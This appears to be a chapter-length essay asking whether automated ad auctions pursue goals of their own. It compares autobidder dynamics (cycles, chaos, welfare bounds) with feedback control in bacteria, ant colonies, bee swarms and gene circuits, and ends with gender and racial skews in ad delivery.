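An ad exchange's operator can choose the payment rule, but the advertisers set their own targets. Prices also don't pass any reward for the whole auction's performance back to the bidders. When the shoe shop makes a sale, it keeps the money, and a bank that lost the impression gains nothing from the better match. In first-price auctions with budget pacing, the bidders' aims can combine into a common objective without anyone planning it, but only under certain bidding rules.

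The designers of the office market chose its goal but left the individual actions to the system, as the owner of a recommender does. That is enough for autonomy as Cristianini and colleagues define it. The market does not meet the requirement of Barandiaran and colleagues that a system have a norm of its own, because nothing happens to it if the offices overheat.

The office market also has the advantage that its auctioneer finds a price that balances all the bids before any cold air moves. An ad exchange sells each impression immediately, while the autobidders are still adjusting their multipliers in response to one another.

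## Whether automated bidding settles down or becomes unpredictable

If an ad auction has a goal, it should return to it after a disturbance. Suppose a large advertiser joins the market for a day and then leaves. Prices rise and then fall, and thousands of autobidders change their multipliers in response. A goal-directed market would end up roughly where it was before. Whether real markets do this depends on how the autobidders react to one another, and the mathematics gives little reason to expect it in general.

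### Hitting a target without settling

Paes Leme and colleagues model a market where the same impressions are always on sale and every autobidder follows the return rule. They scale the values so that every target is 1. Each multiplier then changes at a rate equal to its bidder's slack, the value won minus the money spent, so its change over any period equals the total slack in that period. If it starts at 1.5 and stands at 2.5 after 1,000 units of time, the total slack is 1, or an average of 0.001 per unit of time, whether the multiplier rose smoothly or swung between 1 and 4 on the way. A bidder whose multiplier stays within a fixed range therefore meets its target on average over the long run, even if the market never settles. This result doesn't show how the market as a whole behaves.

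### Two bidders always settle, but not always in the same place

Suppose a shoe shop and a bank compete for two impressions in second-price auctions. The shop values impression X at 2 and Y at 1, and the bank values X at 1 and Y at 2. If both have a multiplier of 2, each wins its favourite at a price of 2, which is exactly what it values that impression at. Neither has any slack, so their bids stay the same.

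Suppose a small disturbance raises the shop's multiplier to 2.1. The bank then has to pay 2.1 for an impression worth 2, so it lowers its multiplier. This makes X cheaper for the shop, which raises its multiplier, and the bank lowers its multiplier further. The gap widens until the shop starts to win Y as well. The multipliers settle at about 2 for the shop and 1 for the bank, with the shop paying 3 for two impressions worth 3 to it. The bank wins nothing and spends nothing. The total value to the two advertisers has permanently dropped from 4 to 3.

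Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a market with two bidders always settles, however many impressions are on sale, provided that each impression is a tiny part of the total and the multipliers don't grow without limit. If the two multipliers are plotted as a point on a plane, a market that cycled for ever would trace a closed loop. But once a bidder's multiplier is above 1, raising it further wins only impressions that cost more than they are worth, which reduces the bidder's slack. As a result, any patch of neighbouring points shrinks over time. The patch inside a closed loop couldn't shrink, because paths can't cross the loop, so no closed loop can exist.

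### Three bidders can cycle for ever

The argument fails with three multipliers, because paths in three dimensions can pass over and under each other. Suppose we add a travel agent and a third impression to the market.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the shoe shop | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the bank | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to the travel agent | 1 | 0 | 2 |

As long as the multipliers are fairly close together, each bidder wins its favourite, and one rival's bid sets the price. If the shop bids more, the bank pays more for Y and has to bid less. The travel agent then pays less for Z and can bid more, which raises the shop's price for X and makes the shop bid less. That cut will have the opposite effect on each bidder in turn, leading the shop to raise its bid again.

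Paes Leme and colleagues simulated this market, using random values in roughly these proportions to avoid ties, and the multipliers kept cycling. Runs from three different starting points ended up in the same cycle, so the market does return to that cycle after a disturbance. A heart also returns to its rhythm after a fright, but the body needs that rhythm, whereas nothing in this market depends on the cycle.

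Bids can follow more complicated patterns in larger markets. In one simulation, nine bidders were linked in groups of three, in an arrangement borrowed from gene circuits, and their bids followed a regular path that never exactly repeated.

### Markets that imitate other systems

Paes Leme and colleagues also prove two general results about what such markets can do. One covers linear dynamical systems, in which each quantity changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of all the quantities, as with a mass bouncing on a spring. For any such system and any finite period, one can design a market whose multipliers follow the same path on a different scale. In one example, two multipliers trace a circle.

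The other result is about logic circuits, the building blocks of computers. Suppose one impression is worth 10 to the bank, and another is worth 4 but always costs 8. If all the bank's rivals have low multipliers, the bank pays 5 for the first impression. The slack of 5 covers the loss of 4 on the second, so the bank's multiplier can rise until the bank wins both. If even one rival has a high multiplier, the first impression costs 8. That leaves a slack of only 2, so the bank can't afford the second impression and its multiplier stays low.

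The bank's multiplier is high only if all its rivals' multipliers are low. Engineers call a component that behaves like this a NOR gate, and they can build any logic circuit from them. The full construction needs extra bidders to keep the multipliers near two levels, such as 1.5 and 3. A circuit of three gates needed 21 bidders.

If the circuit has no loops, the market settles from almost any starting point, and the final multipliers give the circuit's output. Some circuits with loops have no consistent answer. For example, if three bidders form a ring and each one's multiplier must be high exactly when the next one's is low, the market keeps cycling and can serve as a clock.

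A big enough market could in principle work out chess moves, like Dennett's pattern in the Game of Life. An observer who realised this could predict the final multipliers by thinking about chess. Decentralised bidding therefore doesn't rule out very sophisticated behaviour. But to build such a market, a designer would have to choose thousands of values carefully, and the market's apparent interest in chess would come from the designer. An ordinary ad market has no such designer, so the theorem is little help in working out what goals it might have.

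### From cycles to chaos

A market that cycles is still predictable. A chaotic system also follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so its long-range behaviour is practically impossible to predict. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that autobidding can be chaotic too. They support this by designing a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit that is a standard example of chaos.

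Three quantities describe the state of the circuit, and they influence one another linearly except that one of them also responds to its own level along a bent line. Imitating this with autobidders raises two difficulties:

- **Pushing upwards.** The circuit needs some quantities to push others up, whereas autobidders mostly push each other down by raising prices. The researchers therefore add mirror bidders, whose multipliers stay close to 3 minus the multiplier of some other bidder. When the original rises from 1.2 to 1.8, its mirror falls from 1.8 to 1.2. Any bidder whose price the mirror sets now pays less, so the original has in effect pushed that bidder up.
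- **The bent line.** One bidder faces a large set of small impressions with fixed minimum prices. As its multiplier rises, it wins more of them at a loss. The number of impressions at each price determines how quickly its slack falls, so the researchers can produce whatever falling curve they need.

They prove that a market can copy the circuit's rates of change as closely as one likes. But a close copy of a chaotic system isn't automatically chaotic, so they tested the copy by computer. The gap between two nearly identical starting points grew at an estimated rate of 0.142, so it doubled about every five units of model time. They also checked a geometric condition that Zbigniew Galias had used in 1997 to prove chaos in the original circuit, but without the strict control of rounding errors that made his result a proof. The evidence for chaos in this market is strong, but it falls a little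 short of the proof promised in the paper's abstract.

Chaos needs far less machinery if bidders adjust in separate steps, as real software does. The shoe shop and the bank are enough, with the same two impressions as before. Suppose they start with equal multipliers and update them by the rule

new multiplier = old multiplier × e^(step size × slack)

Each wins its favourite, worth 2, at a price equal to the other's multiplier, so the slack is 2 minus the multiplier.

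| Step size | What the multipliers do |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settle at 2 |
| 1.1 | Alternate between about 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 | Wander without repeating |

Large steps make the bidders overshoot, like the machine that turned too sharply towards the light. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that bidding in this market becomes chaotic once the step size reaches about 1.6.

This version of chaos is fragile. With a step size of 1.5, a multiplier that starts at 1.5 goes to 3.18, then 0.54, 4.83 and 0.07. But a bidder has no reason to go below 1 in a second-price auction, because bidding the full value never loses money. If the software enforces that minimum, the multipliers alternate between 1 and about 4.5. The proof also requires both bidders to start with the same multiplier. The imitation of Chua's circuit has neither weakness. Its multipliers stay above 1, and it doesn't need large steps.

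### Constructed markets and real ones

These results show that a market can cycle or become chaotic, but not how common such markets are. The models assume that the same impressions are on sale in every period, that their values never change, and that each autobidder predicts those values perfectly. The bidders have return targets but no budgets. In a real market, the mix of people browsing changes by the hour, and advertisers change their targets. These changes could break a cycle, or they could keep an otherwise stable market from settling. A cycle would also be hard to spot in real data, because bids already rise and fall with daily traffic.

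The payment rule strongly affects whether bidding settles. Under the first-price rule, a bidder's return depends only on its own multiplier, so with a target of 1 every multiplier moves towards 1, and Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the market always settles there. In their simulations of mixed payment rules, one market that cycled under the second-price rule stopped cycling once the first-price rule had a weight of about 15%. Google's switch of its ad exchange to first-price auctions may therefore have made these cycles less likely there. However, a single multiplier is no longer the best way to bid under that rule, and more sophisticated bidding software could bring back the instability.

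*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) comes closest of these studies to a live market. Its simulation uses auction and campaign data from Microsoft's Bing, and all the bidders adjust at once to stay within their budgets. Each bidder did nearly as well as it would have with the best fixed multiplier. The shortfall grew more slowly than the number of auctions to the power of 3/5, so a hundred times as many auctions would make it at most about 16 times as large. This is reassuring for advertisers, but it doesn't establish that the bids settled. In simulations of invented markets in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023), the bids did not always settle within the time simulated, but the bidders still did well.

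### At least half of the best possible total

Both groups prove a limit on how bad the total result can be, even if the bids never settle. They measure the result by liquid welfare, the most the advertisers would have been willing to pay for the impressions they won. If an advertiser has a budget of 100 and wins impressions worth 150, those impressions count as 100, because the advertiser couldn't have paid more. If it also wants two units of value per unit of money, they count as 75.

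Gaitonde and colleagues show that when all bidders use a standard budget-pacing rule, the expected liquid welfare is at least half of what any allocation could achieve, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. Lucier and colleagues extend this guarantee to bidders who also have return targets. Their software keeps one multiplier for the budget and another for the return target, bids with whichever gives the lower bid, and then updates both. The guarantee covers first-price and second-price auctions.

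To see where the half comes from, take an impression that the shoe shop wins but that the best allocation would give to the bank. There are two cases:

1. The bank bid as much as it was willing to pay. The shop then paid at least that amount, so the auction's revenue makes up for the bank's loss.
2. The bank bid less because its budget was holding it back. This happens only after the bank has spent faster than an even share of its budget, and it stops once spending is back on track. Over the whole stretch, the bank spends almost exactly its even share, and the best allocation couldn't have counted for more than that.

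The best total is therefore at most the actual total plus the revenue. Advertisers never pay more than they are willing to, so the revenue is at most the actual total, and the best total is at most twice the actual total. The second case uses the multiplier as a record of past spending. That record is also why return targets hold on average in a market that cycles.

Some equilibria achieve only slightly more than half of the best possible total value. If the shop and the bank each valued their favourite impression at 100 instead of 2, the shop could still end up with both impressions, for a total of 101 when 200 was possible.

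The guarantee holds only if every bidder uses the same rule and adjusts in small steps, and the values come from a stable random source. With large steps, the total can fall. Anagnostides and colleagues found that average value and revenue held up in the chaotic market with two bidders, but fell well below their equilibrium level in another example with a single autobidder facing minimum prices.

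Liquid welfare can also be low even when each bidder does well for itself. Gaitonde and colleagues give an example in which every bidder does about as well as it could have with any fixed multiplier, yet liquid welfare is a tiny fraction of the best possible. In their Bing simulations, one alternative method brought individual bidders closer to their best results but lowered total liquid welfare.

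### An unpredictable path to a predictable average

Unpredictability alone isn't evidence against agency. Nobody can predict the exact path of a dog chasing a squirrel through a wood, but anyone can predict that the dog will stay near the squirrel. A chaotic ad market could similarly pursue a goal in ways nobody can foresee.

However, total value is a poor candidate for that goal. The guarantee only sets a minimum, which a market at 60% of the best possible total meets as well as one at 95%, and no bidder's rule responds to the difference. In the market with the shoe shop and the bank, a small disturbance lowered the total from 4 to 3, and nothing pushed it back up.

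Each advertiser's own return does recover. An observer who attributes goals to the autobidders can predict their average returns far into the future, even in a chaotic market where no one can predict who will win a particular impression next week. An observer who attributed to the market the goal of maximising total value would wrongly predict 4. By Dennett's test, this favours attributing the goals to the autobidders rather than to the market. The stricter test that Jørgensen and colleagues use for groups covers only systems in equilibrium, so it can't be applied to a cycling market.

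First-price auctions are the main exception. In these auctions, the shop and the bank both return to a multiplier of 1 after any disturbance, each wins its favourite, and the total goes back to 4. The market passes the test of returning to its best result, but only because each bidder gets back to 1 without reacting to the other. Two thermostats in separate houses also restore both temperatures after a cold night, but we wouldn't normally say that the pair has a goal.

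### The flash crash of 2010

Automated traders in financial markets have lost stability together. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, gave a central role to a program selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

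High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Some people dispute that the selling program mattered so much. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London and said his fake orders had contributed to the fall.

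An ad market can't have quite the same spiral, because advertisers don't resell impressions to each other, and a return target makes an autobidder bid less when prices rise. The spiral at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped after an automatic safety rule paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to rise. The rule worked by monitoring the price for the whole market, which none of the traders' own targets did. The bidding rules in the autobidding models have no such measurement, since each responds only to its own advertiser's spending and returns.

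## Comparison with biological control systems

Cells, ant colonies and bee swarms also respond to disturbances without a central controller, and biologists readily attribute goals to them. Whether the same reasoning applies to an ad auction depends on what each system senses, adjusts and keeps steady, and on what happens when something disturbs it.

### How a bacterium gets used to food

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing a random new direction. When food becomes more plentiful along its path, it tumbles less often, so it keeps going the same way for longer and moves towards the food.

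To notice changes, the cell has to get used to whatever stays constant. If someone adds a nutrient evenly to the water, tumbling drops at once, then returns to its earlier rate over the next few minutes, although the nutrient is still there. When the return is exact, biologists call this perfect adaptation.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, proposed that the cell uses integral feedback, which means that it adds up its past errors and acts on the total. The cell senses the nutrient with receptors and adjusts them by attaching or removing methyl groups, which are small chemical tags. According to *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025), these tags store the accumulated gap between the cell's current tendency to tumble and its usual one. In simplified form:

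change in tags = rate × (usual tumbling − current tumbling)

Extra tags make the cell tumble more, and their number stops changing only when tumbling returns to its usual level. Suppose tumbling equals the number of tags minus the nutrient level, and its usual value is 10. With 15 tags and a nutrient level of 5, tumbling is at that value. If the nutrient level rises to 9, tumbling falls to 6. If the cell then adds tags equal to half the gap every minute, tumbling climbs to 8, 9, 9.5 and on towards 10. A cell that instead kept one extra tag per unit of the current gap would settle at 8, because it would need a lasting gap of 2 to keep its two extra tags.

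Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied the amounts of the proteins involved. This greatly changed the usual tumbling rate and the time needed to adapt, but not the precision of adaptation. Yi and colleagues argue that only some form of integral feedback can produce such reliable precision. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests, however, that exact adaptation is extremely rare in living cells and that near-exact adaptation may be good enough.

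### The same loop in an autobidder

An autobidder with a return target follows a rule of the same form. Its multiplier is a running total of past slack, just as the tags are a running total of past gaps in tumbling. If a rival bids more and pushes up prices, the multiplier falls until value and spending balance again. Paes Leme and colleagues connect the rule to PID controllers, which correct for the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The rule they analyse uses only the accumulated error, so it is pure integral feedback.

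So the bacterium's counterpart is a single autobidder. There is a weak counterpart for the whole market too, which appears if one adds up the rules of all the bidders. With values scaled so that every target is 1:

change in the sum of the multipliers = total value won − total money spent

If the multipliers stay within bounds, total spending must therefore equal total value on average. The market keeps this one overall quantity steady, but that is little evidence of how well it allocates impressions. In the earlier market with the shoe shop and the bank, value and spending were both 4 before the disturbance and both 3 after it, so the balance returned even though a quarter of the value was lost.

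The bacterium's steady tumbling rate is also useful to the cell. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that a cell's receptors become less sensitive as nutrients rise, so the cell can keep detecting changes across a wide range of concentrations. This adaptation helps the cell find food. In the model of the market, by contrast, nothing uses the balance between total value and total spending to steer anything else.

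### Ants that leave when others return

Red harvester ants live in the deserts of the American Southwest, where they search alone for scattered seeds. Searching dries them out, and they get their water from the fats in the seeds, so a colony has to lose water to gain it. The colony does best to send out more ants when seeds are easy to find, though no ant has a measure of how many there are.

Harvester ants adjust how many foragers go out according to how quickly others return. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed and then goes straight home, so foragers return sooner when food is plentiful. In a narrow entrance tunnel, 5 to 10 centimetres long, they touch antennae with ants waiting to go out, and frequent contacts make the waiting ants leave sooner. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013), in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*,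 put scented ant mimics into nests and found that foraging increased only if the mimics smelled of both food and foragers.

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, disturbed this process in 62 trials on 13 colonies. They stopped foragers from getting back to the nest for about three minutes of a 20-minute observation. Fewer ants then left the nest, and departures recovered, after a lag, once the foragers could return. The researchers model the departure rate like this:

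new rate = old rate + *c* × ants returning − *q* × ants leaving

In the simulations, the rate never drops below 0.01 ants per second, *q* is 0.05, and the term for the fading effect of old contacts is zero. If *c* is also 0.05, the rate holds steady when as many ants return as leave. If ants stop returning, the rate falls by about 5% in each time step and halves in about 14 steps.

This is integral feedback again, and it matches the autobidder's rule almost term by term:

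| | Harvester ant colony | Autobidder |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Departure rate | Bid multiplier |
| What raises it | Ants returning with seeds | Value won |
| What lowers it | Ants leaving | Money spent |
| What it keeps in balance | Departures and returns | Spending and value |

The evidence for the model is good but not as strong as the match with the data suggests. Prabhakar and colleagues gave the model the recorded returns and compared its departures with the real ones, choosing the best *c* separately for each trial, so part of the fit was guaranteed. They then tried values of *c* from other trials of the same colony, which changed the error by 15.5% on average, and they consider this comparable to the effect of chance in the simulation. That comparison is fair at low foraging rates, where chance changed the error by 13%, but not at high rates, where chance changed it by only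 2.6%. The simulated departures also followed returns more closely than the real ones did, perhaps because the model leaves out the shape of the nest.

The experiments show that an ant colony regulates a quantity that no ant stores. An autobidder keeps its multiplier in one place, so the colony is the better example of decentralised control.

However, the table compares a colony with one bidder. Neighbouring colonies compete for foraging ground much as advertisers compete for impressions, so the whole auction corresponds to a patch of desert with all its colonies. If one colony sends out more ants, its neighbours may find fewer seeds and send out fewer ants. Hardly anyone would say the patch has a goal, even though every colony in it does.

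### How a swarm avoids a split decision

A honeybee swarm, by contrast, must make one choice and carry it out. In spring, several thousand bees leave their hive with the queen and hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to the site. When enough scouts support one site, the swarm prepares to fly there. If two sites have equal support, the swarm may never leave or break up in the air.

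Scouts also use a stop signal, in which one bee butts another with her head while vibrating for about a fifth of a second. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but several usually do. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues closely filmed 40 dancing scouts for *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012). Of these scouts, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing, on average, 36 seconds after the signals began.

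The researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest holes and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow to find out which scouts were stopping which.

| Stop signals that dancers received | From scouts of the other box | From scouts of the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
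| After it had chosen | 185 | 210 |

The later figures are roughly what we would expect if scouts signalled to any dancer they met. In two more swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals while the swarm was choosing, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but the difference between 213 and 24 is unlikely to be due to chance.

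Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse a model of this process. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, *U* the uncommitted share, *v* the quality of the sites and *s* the strength of the stop signals. Without random noise:

change in *A* = *v* × *U* + *v* × *U* × *A* − *A* ÷ *v* − *s* × *A* × *B*

The four terms cover scouts that find the site for themselves, scouts that others recruit, scouts that lose interest, and scouts that stop signals from the other side put off. The swarm stays evenly split unless *s* is greater than

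4*v*³ ÷ (*v*² − 1)²

This threshold is about 3.6 for sites of quality 2 and about 1.7 for sites of quality 3. With *s* at 2, a swarm would stay undecided between two poor sites, leaving time for scouts to find something better, but would quickly pick one of two good sites at random. A swarm running out of honey could break the deadlock by signalling more strongly. The paper's introduction reverses this effect of *s*, but the formula and the later discussion both support the version given here. Pais and colleagues suggest that evolution could tune *s* to the sites a species usually finds.

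Nothing like this happens in the sale of a single impression, because the exchange compares the bids once and has a rule for ties. The nearest counterpart is the market with the shoe shop and the bank. Equal multipliers are unstable there, just as an even split is unstable in a swarm with strong stop signals, and which bidder ends up ahead depends on chance.

However, a swarm that ends a deadlock gets a home, whereas the market lost a quarter of its value. The scouts also change whom they signal to once one site has enough support, so their behaviour depends on the state of the whole decision. An autobidder has no signal about the whole market and keeps following the same rule. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* treats the bee colony as a single organism and compares its responses to nest sites with laws that psychologists have found in perception. Treating a group as a single organism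 seems reasonable when it must act as one, which an ad market never has to do.

### Rings of genes and rings of bidders

The closest link between biology and ad auctions is a gene circuit called the repressilator. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built it at Princeton in 2000 by putting three genes into *E. coli*. Each gene makes a protein that suppresses the next gene in a loop. When the first gene is active, it suppresses the second, so the third can become active and suppress the first. The second gene can then become active, and the cycle continues.

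The cells were engineered to glow green when one of the genes was inactive, which made the cycle visible. The glow rose and fell about every 150 minutes, roughly three times as long as a cell takes to divide, so cells passed the state of the cycle on to their descendants. The rhythm was irregular, and at least 40% of the cells in each of three films showed it.

Paes Leme and colleagues build rings of bidders on the same plan. For each link, they create an impression that one bidder values about twice as much as the bidder before it in the ring. The market with the shoe shop, the bank and the travel agent was a ring of three. Raising one bidder's multiplier raises the price that the next one pays, which lowers the next one's multiplier. The higher price has the same role as the suppressing protein.

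What happens next depends on whether the number of bidders is odd or even:

- **Even rings settle.** In a ring of four, the multipliers can alternate between high and low all the way round. Each high bidder holds down the next, and each low one leaves the next free to rise. There are two such patterns, and the starting point determines which one appears.
- **Odd rings keep cycling.** In a ring of five, alternation leaves two high bidders side by side, and one of them should be holding the other down. When it does, the conflict moves along to the next pair.

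In simulations, a ring of four bidders settled into a stable outcome while a ring of five kept cycling, as biologists predict for rings of genes. The shop and the bank form a ring of two when they compete for two impressions, so their market settled into one of two lopsided outcomes.

The match isn't exact, because a higher rival bid sometimes helps a bidder. Suppose the bank values an impression at 2 and has a multiplier of 1.5, so it bids 3. If the shop bids 2.9, the bank wins, pays 2.9 and loses 0.9. If the shop raises its bid to 3.1, the bank no longer wins, and its slack improves by 0.9. Paes Leme and colleagues find that this effect is small unless the shop's multiplier is very high, so the theory of gene rings still predicts the simulations well, though they don't prove that it always will.

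The comparison supports the claim that rings of suppression behave alike whether genes or bidders form them, but it doesn't show that the market has a purpose. An ad market that cycles is more like Elowitz and Leibler's artificial circuit than like an evolved daily clock. They built the circuit from genes that aren't part of any natural clock, and it does nothing for the cell that carries it. Evolved daily clocks keep much better time, and their rhythm is useful to the organism.

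### Why selection matters

Biologists can say what a colony's behaviour is for because natural selection acts on whole colonies. Harvester ant colonies differ in how they regulate foraging, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that these differences last from year to year. Gordon reported in 2013 that colonies that foraged less on dry days tended to have more offspring colonies.

Selection of this kind aligns the parts with the whole. Worker ants and bees rarely have offspring of their own, so their genes spread mainly through the success of the colony. A rule that made a forager useless to its colony would tend to die out with the colony. This alignment gives colonies much of the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an agent, but it is imperfect and partly depends on enforcement. For example, honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, and other workers eat most of them.

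Something similar could happen to ad auctions if exchanges varied, some did better than others, and the features of the successful ones spread. All three seem true to some extent. Exchanges have different fees and rules, unpopular ones can close, and operators can copy a pricing rule that works elsewhere. But competition between exchanges is a weak source of unity for two reasons.

An ad exchange can succeed without allocating impressions well, for example if its owner ties it to another product, as Google did with its ad server. A more serious problem for the comparison with an ant colony is that bidders don't share the fate of any one exchange. A bidding firm can buy through several exchanges and, if one closes, spend the same budgets elsewhere, an option a worker ant doesn't have. Competition may therefore shape an exchange's rules without making the bidders serve the exchange.

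Redesign by operators is a stronger candidate, and it resembles breeding more than natural selection. Suppose an operator tries hundreds of small changes a year and keeps those that raise revenue. After ten years the rules could be very good at raising revenue, even if no engineer understood why they worked. If the operator also owns most of the autobidders, it can change the bidding software and the auction rules together and keep the combinations that earn the most. The parts would then have been chosen for their contribution to one result, as the parts of an organism are.

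This is the best argument that an ad auction could acquire a purpose of its own over time. It applies much better to a platform that supplies its own bidding software than to an open exchange with many independent bidders. Even on such a platform, advertisers set their own targets and leave if the software doesn't follow them. Such redesign also builds in the operator's purpose, which fits the view that the company is the real agent. A breeder who wants milk likewise gets cows that give more of it, but the cow, unlike the auction, was already an agent with needs of its own before anyone shaped it for a purpose.

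### Levin's account of agency at many scales

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that agency comes in degrees and exists at many scales at once, in cells, organs, animals and swarms. He would not make it depend on a history of selection. He compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal they can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings over a few minutes, while a person can work for something on another continent that will happen after her death.

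Much of Levin's evidence comes from growing tissue. He and his colleagues produced tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places. Most still developed fairly normal faces, because the parts moved by unusual routes to roughly the right positions. The researchers also worked with flatworms, which can regrow from fragments. When they briefly disrupted the electrical communication between cells, some fragments grew a head at each end. When they cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although their genes had not changed. Levin concludes that the tissue stores a target shape, which the experiment had changed. He similarly explains cancer as cells that lose contact with the tissue around them and return to the smaller goals of a single cell.

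Levin places a system on the scale according to which methods work best for predicting and controlling it. Changing what a clock does means altering its parts, whereas a thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to training, and a person may respond to reasons. An operator changes an ad auction mostly by altering its rules, as with a clock, while each advertiser can change the setting of its own autobidder. No setting controls the whole pattern of ads. By Levin's test, the ordinary auction seems to have less agency than the autobidders in it, although it is far larger. The office market for cold air ranks higher because its designers made the whole system even out temperatures.

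Levin's critics think he stretches mental language too far. The philosopher Fred Adams, writing about bacteria and plants, has argued that processing information is not enough for cognition. Gardner and Baulin object to definitions of agency that include thermostats. Their objection also applies to Levin, who accepts that his definition includes them and places such devices near the bottom of his scale.

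A more specific objection is that some of Levin's evidence has a simpler explanation. If someone pushes a ring of four bidders from one stable pattern into the other, it will stay there, just as the flatworms went on growing two heads. A system with two stable states can retain the effects of a past disturbance without representing a target. The tadpoles are harder to explain this way, since their parts reached similar positions from many different starting points. Levin can also reply, much as Dennett would, that thinking in terms of target shapes has led to experiments biologists would not otherwise have tried. That is a good reason to use the idea in research on tissue, but nobody has yet got comparable results by attributing a target to an ad auction.

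## Whether outcomes nobody chose count as goals

An online ad auction can show a job ad mainly to men even though the employer wanted women to see it too. Automated bidders can also keep prices low over thousands of auctions without any agreement to do so. Nobody chooses these outcomes, and their regularity alone proves little about whether they are goals of the system, even if it makes them look like goals. Ad exchanges also regularly heat their server rooms, and that heat is only a side effect.

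### Blocking the first route

A better test is to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another. If it does, the outcome is a goal of the system and not a side effect. Suppose a woman walks to work past a bakery every morning and arrives smelling of bread. If the council closes the street, she takes another street to the office but doesn't look for another bakery. Getting to work is her goal and smelling of bread is a side effect, although the two always happened together before the street closed.

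William James drew a similar contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card and never go round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it to reach her.

A river passes a crude version of the test by flowing around a landslide, so the test should also require that the new route depend on a signal that could mislead the system, as a candle misleads a thermostat. A prisoner in a locked cell fails the test because he has no other route, though he still wants to leave. If the woman's new street also has a bakery, she will still smell of bread, and an observer might conclude that she wanted to. The observer can avoid this mistake by separating the two outcomes, much as Kenton and colleagues separated the mouse's position from the cheese.

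### A careers ad that reached more men

In a study published in 2019, the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They set it to reach men and women alike, but it reached over 20% more men. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so the software can't simply have learnt that women ignore such ads. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially young women, so an ad placed wherever impressions are cheap is shown to more men.

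Price competition can do this even if no bidder or model treats men and women differently when placing the careers ad. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are browsing, and shops bid more to reach the women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions with a top rival bid of 3 cents | 500 | 250 |
| Impressions with a top rival bid of 6 cents | 500 | 750 |

The careers service values everyone equally, so it bids the same amount for everyone. In a second-price auction, a bid of 5 cents wins 500 men and 250 women for $22.50, which makes the audience two thirds male. A bid of 7 cents wins all 2,000 people for $97.50, and the audience is evenly split between men and women. The audience is therefore skewed when the budget is small, but not when it is large enough to reach everyone.

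In experiments on Facebook, Ali and colleagues found that an ad's budget affected the gender mix of its audience (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). Their ad's audience was over 55% male when the daily budget was very low and under 45% male when it was high.

This kind of skew fails the substitution test. If enough shops left the auction that women's impressions became as cheap as men's, the careers ad would reach women and men equally, and no bidder or rule would find another way to favour men.

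### Predictions that produce a skew

Ali and colleagues found causes besides prices. They ran job ads with identical targeting, and the audience still depended on the job. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. In another experiment, they made their ads' pictures almost completely transparent, so that software could read them but people couldn't see them. The skew remained, which suggests that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures and predicting who would find each ad relevant.

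This skew is harder to classify because it might persist despite an attempt to block it. If Facebook deleted every user's sex from its data, the model could still use the pages people follow to predict who will click on an ad for lumber jobs. The ad would still reach a mostly male audience, but by a different method, so the system would seem to pass the test.

But this case is like the second bakery. The model is built to find likely clicks, and showing the ad to men is one way to find them. An experimenter could test whether the model's goal is clicks or a male audience by writing a lumber ad that women click on as often as men. If the model learnt this and the audience evened out, clicks were the goal and the male audience was a side effect. If the audience stayed male even though this meant fewer clicks, the skew itself would be a better candidate for the goal. Nothing in these experiments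 points to the second result. The goal also belongs to one piece of the operator's software, so we would learn little about the auction as a whole even from a clear pass.

### Meta's added controller

The US Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over the skewed delivery of housing ads. In the settlement, Meta promised to build the Variance Reduction System. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the system repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad with the people eligible to see it. If the audience has too many men, it changes the bidding to slow delivery to men, speed up delivery to women, or both.

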